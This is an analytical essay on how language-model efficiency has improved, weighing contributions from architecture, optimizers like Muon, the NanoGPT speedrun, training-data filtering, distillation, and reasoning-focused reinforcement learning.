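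The 88% is more reliable than the total. The two changes kept a majority of the logarithmic gain in all these variations, although that partly reflects what the researchers chose to include. They left out better data and tokenizers because the published estimates were too uncertain, and they used other people's results for mixture of experts, which is hard to test in tiny models. Giving any of these a higher value would reduce the share of the transformer and the new split. Less famous innovations may also be missing, and the study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

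Another weakness is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Similar effort on LSTMs might narrow the gap. Tuning seems to have done this for plain gradient descent, which people long considered much worse than Adam for transformers, until one study found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

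Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend more on fundamentally new architectures than on refinements. The history they describe supports the optimists' view that one architecture can contribute more than all the smaller improvements combined. But it contains only one such architecture in eleven years, and a single case is almost no help in estimating when the next will come.

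### Progress with no new ideas

The fitted exponents also show how fast efficiency would appear to grow if budgets kept rising but designs stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If the gain over an LSTM grows as C^0.35, which lies between the exponents from their fits, it rises each year by a factor of

4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.64.

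The reported progress is about 63% a year for a series of identical mixture-of-experts transformers with growing budgets, measured against LSTMs. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its yearly progress against them is zero. It would appear to improve even faster than 63% a year if it were measured against transformers that kept following Kaplan's advice.

| Reference method | How the gain grows with compute | Apparent progress per year |
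|---|---|---|
| LSTM | C^0.35 | 1.64-fold |
| Transformer with Kaplan's split, above about 10^23 FLOP | C^0.51 | 2.05-fold |
| Transformer with the best split | Constant | None |

After five years, someone comparing against the LSTM would report about a 12-fold gain, but this apparent progress would stop once budgets stopped growing.

Forecasters should therefore judge whether the search for better designs is succeeding by comparing new designs with current transformers at the same compute. Statistical estimates whose data begin before 2017 can't show this, because they combine new discoveries with the growing value of old ones.

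### Optimizers

Optimizers are a useful comparison to architectures because a developer can change the optimizer without redesigning the model. An optimizer starts from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. AdamW divides each of these rates by its typical recent size, so weights with small gradients still change.

Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, updates each matrix of weights as a whole. The update computed from the gradient is also a matrix, which stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and a few directions usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes the stretching factors roughly equal. Factors of 10, 1 and 0.1 would each become about 1, so the model also learns in directions that would otherwise have almost no effect.

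Papers on new optimizers have often claimed to double training speed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten such optimizers with AdamW and found that many of those claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. After they tuned each optimizer separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped, none of the ten was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

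Even this advantage shrank as the models grew, with Muon's speedup over AdamW falling from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. On a set of practical tests, the larger model averaged 67.0 with Muon and 67.2 with AdamW, so Muon's lower loss did not visibly improve the results. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but Wen and colleagues did not train a model that large. The ranking also changed with the amount of training text. Muon did best at around 20 tokens per parameter, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at about 160.

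Muon does better in other tests. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW in experiments with up to 4 billion parameters, a gain of 1.1 to 1.2. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) cites one study in which matrix-based optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient up to 1.4 billion parameters, and another in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute. The second result would be a gain of 1.9, but Wen and colleagues point out that the study used only one ratio of text to parameters.

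*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the advantage can be kept from shrinking. AdamW and Muon usually include weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step. In many layers, normalization cancels the effect of the weights' overall size, so only their direction affects the loss. Weight decay still matters there because a given update turns larger weights less. It therefore controls the speed of learning indirectly, and the best setting shifts as models grow. The paper's method, Hyperball, fixes the size of each weight matrix and each update, so the learning rate directly sets how far the matrix turns.

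With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% without it, and the advantage grew with longer training. The best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 across the widths and depths tested, compared with up to 4 for the usual versions. This suggests that at least part of the earlier decline came from poor settings.

At 8 billion parameters, their version of Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. If the C4 formula applied, this would match the effect of roughly twice the compute, a surprisingly large gain given the results at smaller sizes. But they chose the settings for both runs by hand, and the earlier study had shown that imperfect tuning of AdamW can by itself produce an apparent twofold gain.

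Researchers have not settled whether an optimizer can change the slope of a scaling law, as the transformer seems to have done. Ramani and Jain studied this in a simplified network that trains only its last layer. On data with roughly the statistical pattern of natural language, the exponent for loss against model size was 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 with one for AdamW. With these exponents, doubling the model's size would cut loss by 19% for the Muon stand-in and 11% for the AdamW one. They warn that their network leaves out attention and most of what a language model learns. The results at 1.2 billion parameters give no sign of an advantage that large. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same slope for plain gradient descent and AdamW in real but tiny transformers.

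Muon probably offers a gain of 1.1x to 1.9x, well short of a breakthrough, but Moonshot used a version of it in Kimi K2 in 2025, about a year after its invention. Developers evidently adopt modest improvements quickly when they can add them to an existing design, so they are less likely to overlook a large improvement that they could add in the same way.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, tracks many small improvements under fixed conditions. Contestants train a language model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its validation loss reaches 3.28, and the fastest run on eight H100 chips holds the record. The starting point was a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer and the code. A separate track for a model with 350 million parameters has a target loss of 2.92.

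Training took 45 minutes in May 2024 and 1.43 minutes in March 2026, according to METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities. A post collected on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. By then, training was about 35 times as fast as in May 2024.

A METR researcher used an AI coding tool to classify the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. On average, each record shortened training by only about 4%. Simple or moderately difficult changes together produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. For example, one contestant gained 30% by adopting a newly released library for attention. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that each saved an estimated half a second to four seconds. They range from skipping one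 feed-forward layer to loading data in the background.

#### From a 31-fold speedup to a yearly rate

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but the first contestants were mostly catching up with existing methods. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and only 1.6 to ideas they invented, including Muon. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the whole gain is about 1.6-fold a year.

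METR reports that Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill, in separate analyses, also estimate that compute efficiency has grown about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019. Their estimates of the total improvement differ much more. Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold, while Whitfill estimates that training on the same hardware became 707 times as fast, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips.

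A rate of 1.6-fold a year is well below the three- to tenfold estimated from released models. One reason is that the contest holds the data fixed, so it excludes any gain from better text. It also fixes the model at a small size, so an improvement that helps only large models can't help anyone win. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain at 10^16 FLOP was about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year, so we would expect slow progress at small scale if their account is right.

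The contest doesn't suggest that ideas have run out, either. By METR's classification, which is partly a matter of judgment, only one of the first twenty records depended on an invention, but a third of the later ones did. The later inventions include a new form of attention and a method that adds information about pairs of tokens to every layer. The public history leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate from it how much effort each improvement took.

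#### The optimizer track

Another track fixes the model as well as the data and counts training steps instead of time, so it tests optimizers. Wen, Dang and colleagues give results for AdamW and two matrix-based optimizers, Muon and KL-SOAP. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives the figures for May 2026.

| Entry | Steps to a loss of about 3.28 |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 |
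| AdamW with Hyperball | 4,875 |
| Muon | 3,325 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 |
| KL-SOAP with Hyperball | 3,125 |
| Best human entry, May 2026 | 2,990 |
| AI agents, May 2026 | 2,930 |

Muon appears to be 1.7 times as fast as AdamW here, a larger speedup than Wen and colleagues found with careful tuning. The AdamW entry was a single run, so contestants may have put less work into it. Hyperball did not reduce the number of steps Muon needed, which is unsurprising if Hyperball mainly helps at larger sizes.

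Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two AI agents work on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs, used about 14,000 hours of chip time and finished 2% ahead of the best human entry. This is evidence that AI systems can find improvements with little human help, though this one was small and took many attempts. The agents could change only the optimizer and related settings, so the result doesn't show whether they would find a new architecture. On the main track, METR judged all four records credited to AI agents by March 2026 to be shallow or moderate, though not clearly different from recent human records.

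#### Transfer to larger models

Muon is the best evidence that improvements from the speedrun can work in much larger models. It produced the contest's third record, and METR notes that developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, a model from Z.ai. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, his low-cost model that matches GPT-2, also came from the speedrun. The full-sized GPT-2 has about twelve times as many parameters as the contest's model, so at least some of the changes work in models larger than the one contestants designed them for.

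But nanochat is tiny by commercial standards. Eight H100s can perform roughly 10^18 operations in 77 seconds, and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about ten million times as many. METR expects tricks that suit only small models to fail at that scale. Contestants have no reason to avoid such tricks, because they win by reaching a set loss with one size of model.

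## Controlled experiments on training data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in training data. Controlled experiments mostly support him for small models and multiple-choice tests, but they don't show how much of the progress in the largest models comes from data.

In an essay reproduced in the forum thread *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, Millidge proposes counting data separately from compute and algorithms. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He also points to Microsoft's small Phi models and to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which as far as he can tell comes mostly from labeling data for large AI companies. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled them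 for an exam. Llama 2 is probably better on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

Millidge relies on experience in the field and gives few measurements. He notes that Qwen3's training data were larger as well as better suited to the tests, so the Qwen example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. As a cleaner experiment, he proposed training an old and a new architecture on both old and new data with the same compute.

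### Old and new recipes on old and new text

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor Han did something close to this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, meaning an architecture with its optimizer and training settings, and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more heavily filtered sample of the web.

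Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and text collections with up to 10^19 FLOP, choosing the best balance of model size and tokens for each. They couldn't compare losses fairly because the training texts differed, so they averaged scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each newer recipe or collection over the 2019 version.

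| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| New recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

They conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, giving each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the measured joint gain is only about a third of the product of the two separate gains, with a range of about 11 to 20 within one standard deviation.

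Both results can be true because points on a test don't convert into compute at a fixed rate. Suppose new text adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and halving the compute costs a model with either improvement 2 points. The text is then equivalent to 8 times the compute (three halvings), and the recipe to 2.8 times (one and a half halvings). Suppose the two together add 9 points, the sum of their separate gains. If the model with both improvements loses 2.5 points per halving, it falls back to the old score after 3.6 halvings, so the joint gain is equivalent to 12 times the compute, while the product of the separate gains is 23 times. The 88% also describes the whole grid, so the newest recipe on the newest text could still fall short of the pattern. Patel and Han trained each combination only once.

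Because of this overlap, the credit that text and recipes each get depends on which is added first. A new recipe gives a gain of 3.7 on the old text, but only about 1.25 once the new text is in place. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley method does, gives 7.0 for text and 2.1 for recipes, so text accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes changing the data first, then the architecture and finally the training settings, an order that would understate the architecture's contribution if the gains overlapped in the same way.

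This experiment doesn't compare data with an architectural breakthrough, because its recipes begin after the transformer had replaced the LSTM and the changes Patel and Han list don't include mixture of experts. They think model research mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory, and most of that benefit would not appear at 10^19 FLOP. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they expect the real uncertainty about recipes to exceed their error bars. Their yearly gain of 1.24-fold is well below the 1.6-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps the data fixed.

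The gain from better text may also shrink in larger models. A small model has too few parameters to waste any on junk, whereas a large one may be able to absorb the junk and still benefit from the useful text mixed in. The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and research papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, presumably because patents are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. A coding test would probably favor different collections.

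### What the best filters select

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran controlled comparisons with up to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thousand times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment. Participants select training text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, then train the same transformer with the same settings at each size.

The best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it to recognize answers to instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", then kept the 10% of documents that most resembled them. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on those documents averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when they trained the classifier to recognize Wikipedia instead. In a smaller test, adding Wikipedia, books and research papers to their filtered text lowered the average from 31.1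 to 29.9. The text that helps a model on these tests evidently differs from what an editor would call good writing.

The table compares the paper's collection, DCLM-Baseline, with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The first four models are the same size and use the same training recipe. Llama 2 is about the same size.

| Training text | Tokens | 22 tasks | All 53 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
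| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 24.5 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 25.0 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 31.8 | 50.8 |
| Meta's data (Llama 2 7B) | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 34.1 | 45.8 |

DCLM-Baseline beats FineWeb-Edu on all three measures with half the tokens, a gain of more than a factor of 2. The longer DCLM run used a seventh of Llama 2's compute. It scored higher on MMLU, about the same on the 22 tasks and lower on all 53, so the gain is above, about or below 7 depending on the test. Part of that gain arises because Meta trained a small model for a very long time. Under the C4 scaling formula, a better balance of size and tokens would have reached the same loss with about 1.8 times less compute. That leaves a factor of roughly 4 for the text and everything else that differed.

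Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the improvement. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. But text that answers questions with explanations can prepare a model for a question-and-answer test even if none of the test questions leaked.

These results give some reason to trust data experiments on small models. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores for models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for models with 7 billion, and scores at 3 billion had a correlation of 0.98 with those at 7 billion. Researchers can therefore use small models to identify better text, although the size of its advantage might change with scale.

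In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe making FineWeb-Edu. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and used it to select 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this filtering raised scores on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of the filtered data also matched the MMLU score of one trained on 300 billion tokens of Matrix, another dataset.

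However, the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was generally better at predicting broad web text, Reddit and Twitter. The same filter can therefore have a gain of 8 when measured on an exam and a gain of less than 1 when measured by the loss on ordinary web pages.

This helps reconcile Millidge with Gundlach and colleagues, who explained most of the estimated efficiency gain without any contribution from data. Like Ho and colleagues, they measured how well models predict text, and filtering training data for exams may improve that little or even make it worse. In the thread on Millidge's essay, a coauthor of the Gundlach paper says its results concern loss and don't show what improved capabilities more broadly. If so, the share of progress that comes from data depends on whether "progress" means lower loss or higher test scores.

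Two teams that trained on similar amounts of text got opposite results on the same test, each finding its own dataset better. Li and colleagues found that training on DCLM-Baseline gave higher MMLU scores than training on FineWeb-Edu. *SmolLM2* (2025), which shares several authors with the FineWeb paper, reports the reverse.

### How much cheaper text made GPT-2

Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 seem to show a large gain from better data, but OpenAI also used its text inefficiently. Training on FineWeb-Edu, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, with under 30 billion tokens, and the smallest with under 10 billion. If OpenAI trained on about 100 billion tokens, as he estimates, he needed less than a third as many for the largest model and less than a tenth as many for the smallest.

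But OpenAI had only about 10 billion different tokens and went through them roughly ten times. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimate what such repetition is worth. They extend the usual scaling law to

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β,

where D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or reworded ones, and η is how much each of those is worth compared with a new one. Their fit gives

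η = (R/r)(1 − e^(−r/R)), with r = D′/D.

At first η is close to 1. As r grows, the total benefit of repetition levels off at what R × D extra new tokens would provide, or R times the original text.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 9 billion new tokens, their constants make R about 4.5. OpenAI's 100 billion tokens would then train the model about as well as 46 billion new ones. Avoiding repetition alone would have saved more than half the training, leaving a factor of about 1.5 to be explained by better text. This calculation is rough because Qin and colleagues trained no model above 600 million parameters and used different text. Gundlach also warns that the number of times OpenAI repeated its data, assumed here to be ten, could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

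The tenfold saving for the smallest GPT-2 is also misleading because of how much text the model trained on. It has 124 million parameters and saw about 800 tokens per parameter, forty times the Chinchilla ratio. Extra text hardly helps at that ratio, so slightly better text can replace an enormous amount of additional text. Gundlach guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, improved efficiency two- to fourfold over this period. He thinks much of the remaining gain came from having more text, repeating it less and choosing the right amount for the model.

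Comparisons between developers can have the same problem. A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that Gopher reached the same HellaSwag score as two later model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute. The reply presents this as evidence of better algorithms, though no method in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Byrnes answers that Gopher's developers had about twenty times as much text from books. Better text or better tuning could be responsible, and only a matched test could distinguish between them.

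### Distillation and synthetic text

When a larger model helps train a smaller one, people usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, which can make the saving look enormous. In distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns from text that the larger one (the teacher) writes or from the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. These probabilities give the student more information per token than a web page does, because they show which words would have fitted besides the one the author chose.

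Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the model that writes it, and training on it takes 6 per parameter of the model being trained. Qin and colleagues reworded text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they trained a 600-million-parameter model on the result, each reworded token took 3.4 billion operations to write and 3.6 billion to train on. Including the writing nearly doubles the compute, but they leave it out because it can be done separately from training.

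The omission matters more with a larger teacher. Qin and colleagues cite a study in which training was 5 to 10 times as fast when about 30% of the text was reworded. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters writes that 30% for a student with 1 billion. Each written token costs 140 billion operations, so the average cost per training token rises from 6 billion to 48 billion. This would cancel an eightfold speedup, even without counting the teacher's own training. (A developer that reuses the text for many students can spread the cost.)

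The smaller figure is useful to a company that already has a teacher model, but not for predicting progress in the strongest models, which may have no teacher. Adopting distillation also gives a developer's small models a large but mostly one-time improvement. After that, they tend to improve only as fast as their teachers, unless the method itself gets better.

This weakens one of Millidge's examples. Li and colleagues report that the Phi developers used OpenAI's GPT models to write textbook-style training data. The Phi models therefore benefited from compute not counted in their own training budgets. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of FineWeb-Edu, whose filter was trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B.

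Researchers also dispute whether these gains count as data or algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes classifies distillation and synthetic text as data, while one reader objected that better synthetic text comes from better algorithms. Both kinds of gain are software progress in the broad sense. More importantly for forecasts of a breakthrough, a developer can get either kind with the transformer it already has.

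### How long gains from data can continue

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute quadruples every year while web text grows by 3%. Developers who follow the Chinchilla rule double their training tokens each time compute quadruples. After five years they would need 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16%.

Filtering makes the shortage of text worse. Training on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, would take about 25 passes through FineWeb-Edu or 9 through DCLM-Baseline. Strict filters work well in small experiments, but a developer training at this scale would have to repeat the filtered text many times or loosen the filters and accept worse text.

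*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites the earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit fades quickly. Qin and colleagues find that the limit also depends on model size. The table applies their fitted constants to models with 20 new tokens per parameter. It shows the most that repeating or rewording text could achieve, as a multiple of the original text.

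| Parameters | Repeating the text | Rewording it |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 5.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 billion | 3.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 7 billion | 2.5 times | 1.0 times |
| 70 billion | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |

Only the first row lies within the range of their experiments, and the last is more than a hundred times beyond it. The figures for rewording may also be too pessimistic, because a model with 1.7 billion parameters did the rewriting, and its output would probably do little to improve a much larger model. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found that a shortage of text harms larger models more, in tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

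Better training methods can get more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combines several techniques, including weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, which discourages a model from memorizing repeated text. With unlimited compute, the standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss as the best version. Xu and colleagues add a second prediction task in which they hide random words of the input, and estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The added task requires more compute per training step, so it helps only developers who are limited by text rather than compute.

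These are large gains, but the need for text grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, that growth cancels out a 5.17-fold saving in about two years and four months. The saving also comes from experiments with 200 million tokens, while DeepSeek used about 165,000 times as many. The paper's fitted trend suggests that the saving would persist with more text, but nobody has tested this near commercial scale.

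One person replying in the thread on Millidge's essay argues that developers ran short of good web text some time ago and began making more. They generate synthetic text, build tasks for reinforcement learning and pay experts to write examples. Patel and Han's experiment provides no evidence on how far this can go, because most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same web archive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, but this leaves open whether that progress can continue when the source of the data changes.

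Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, citing latent attention, Muon and methods that make reinforcement learning work. He thinks this could continue as easy improvements in data run out. A shortage of text would raise the value of an architecture that learns more from each token. The Olmo hybrid already learns modestly more per token, but a shortage would not make larger gains easier to find.

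## Capability gains from later training and longer reasoning

Since 2024 the leading AI models have improved about twice as fast as before, while published designs have changed only gradually. Much of the extra progress seems to have come from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from having models reason at length before they answer. Developers can add both to their existing transformers.

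### Faster progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the best score among models without a long reasoning stage rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that release, the line fitted to reasoning models was also almost 5 points above the line for models without long reasoning, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

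According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. The line fitted to models released up to June had projected 165.3. By November, two newer models had scored higher than Astra.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time, have grown 40% faster since October 2024. However, METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached. Time horizons therefore support an acceleration in 2024 but can't show whether it has continued. Epoch AI's analysis also dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If that date is right, something besides reasoning models must also have contributed, although the early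 data are uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later models' results. For the ECI, time horizons and an index of math benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. A fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could easily be too little to show a change.

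None of these trends shows what caused the gains, because within a few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more compute on each answer and had models write out their reasoning. Smooth accelerating curves also fit some of the measures well, so there may not have been a sudden break.

Pairs of models that share a design are more informative. The table takes four pairs from Epoch AI's ECI data.

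| Earlier model | Later model | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 133.1 → 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B, thinking version (July 2025) | 139.0 → 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 140.6 → 146.1 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updated (August 2026) | 149.2 → 155.2 | 5.9 |

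The last row assumes that DeepSeek kept the same design when it updated the model, as the unchanged name suggests. Each gain is about 6 points, as much as the best non-reasoning models used to gain in a year. The scores are uncertain by several points, and later versions may differ in other ways besides their reasoning. The first gain may be an underestimate because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, as Anson Ho and Arden Berg point out in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

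DeepSeek's change of architecture brought a smaller gain than a later update did. The first V4-Pro had new attention, new residual connections and more than twice as many parameters as V3.2, yet it scored only 2.8 points higher. The update, four months later, added twice that. DeepSeek may have released the first version before finishing its later training, in which case 2.8 points understates what the new design could do.

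### How a model learns to reason

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results. In one common method, the model makes several attempts, say eight, at a math problem with a known answer, writing out its working each time. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

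If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. Over many problems, the model more often does things that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or trying a second method. Nobody has to write the solutions. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against tests.

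Reasoning training works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem one time in ten thousand, the chance is 0.08%. This may be why Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. Someone who tested it on the models of 2019 would probably have given up on it.

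After this training, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, often for thousands of tokens. The network still does a fixed amount of computation per token, but the model can now use more tokens on a harder question, and each step can draw on the steps written before it. A model that uses 37 billion parameters performs about 7 × 10^14 operations over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a hundred times as many as for a 100-token answer. Developers have therefore worked around the limit of fixed computation per token without replacing the architecture, which makes a replacement somewhat less valuable than it seemed when porby criticized that limit in 2022.

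### A tenfold gain and what it costs to run

Ho and Berg estimate that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would be needed to match the score of o1, an early reasoning model, and divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across other models and math tests, the gains ranged from 1 to 100.

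They made the same calculation for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model can answer with or without extended reasoning, so they could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, so in a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of roughly 3.

They expect that the reasoning models took less than 20% more compute to train. Compute per answer rose far more. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 wrote 2–3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Extended reasoning multiplied that by another 10–20, for a total of 20–60 times as many tokens per answer.

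Whether longer reasoning saves compute overall depends on how many answers the model gives. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. Reasoning multiplies the compute per answer by 40. Getting the same improvement from pretraining would take 10 times the training compute, or another 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer scaled model size and data equally, the larger model would use about 3.2 times as much compute per answer as the original. Reasoning would then use 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP more per answer than the larger model, but less compute overall until the model had given about 24 billion such answers. That favors reasoning for hard problems and a larger model for routine ones. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 doesn't include the extra compute that reasoning uses for each answer.

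The cost of a given level of performance has fallen quickly, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, although the best scores often required more expensive models. In November 2026, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

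The estimate of 10 is rough because it depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from, and Claude 3.7 may have had other improvements. The gain also varies by task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs. It made little difference to guessing where a photograph was taken or to writing fiction. Ho and Berg suspect that tasks with easily checked answers benefit most, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the ECI may overstate progress on other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

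### How long the gains can continue

Outsiders know much less about how reinforcement learning scales than about how pretraining does. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend. Anthropic once informally estimated post-training progress at threefold a year, but gave no reasoning. Epoch AI also cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement learning algorithms made a bigger difference as training went on, much as the transformer's advantage seems to have grown with compute.

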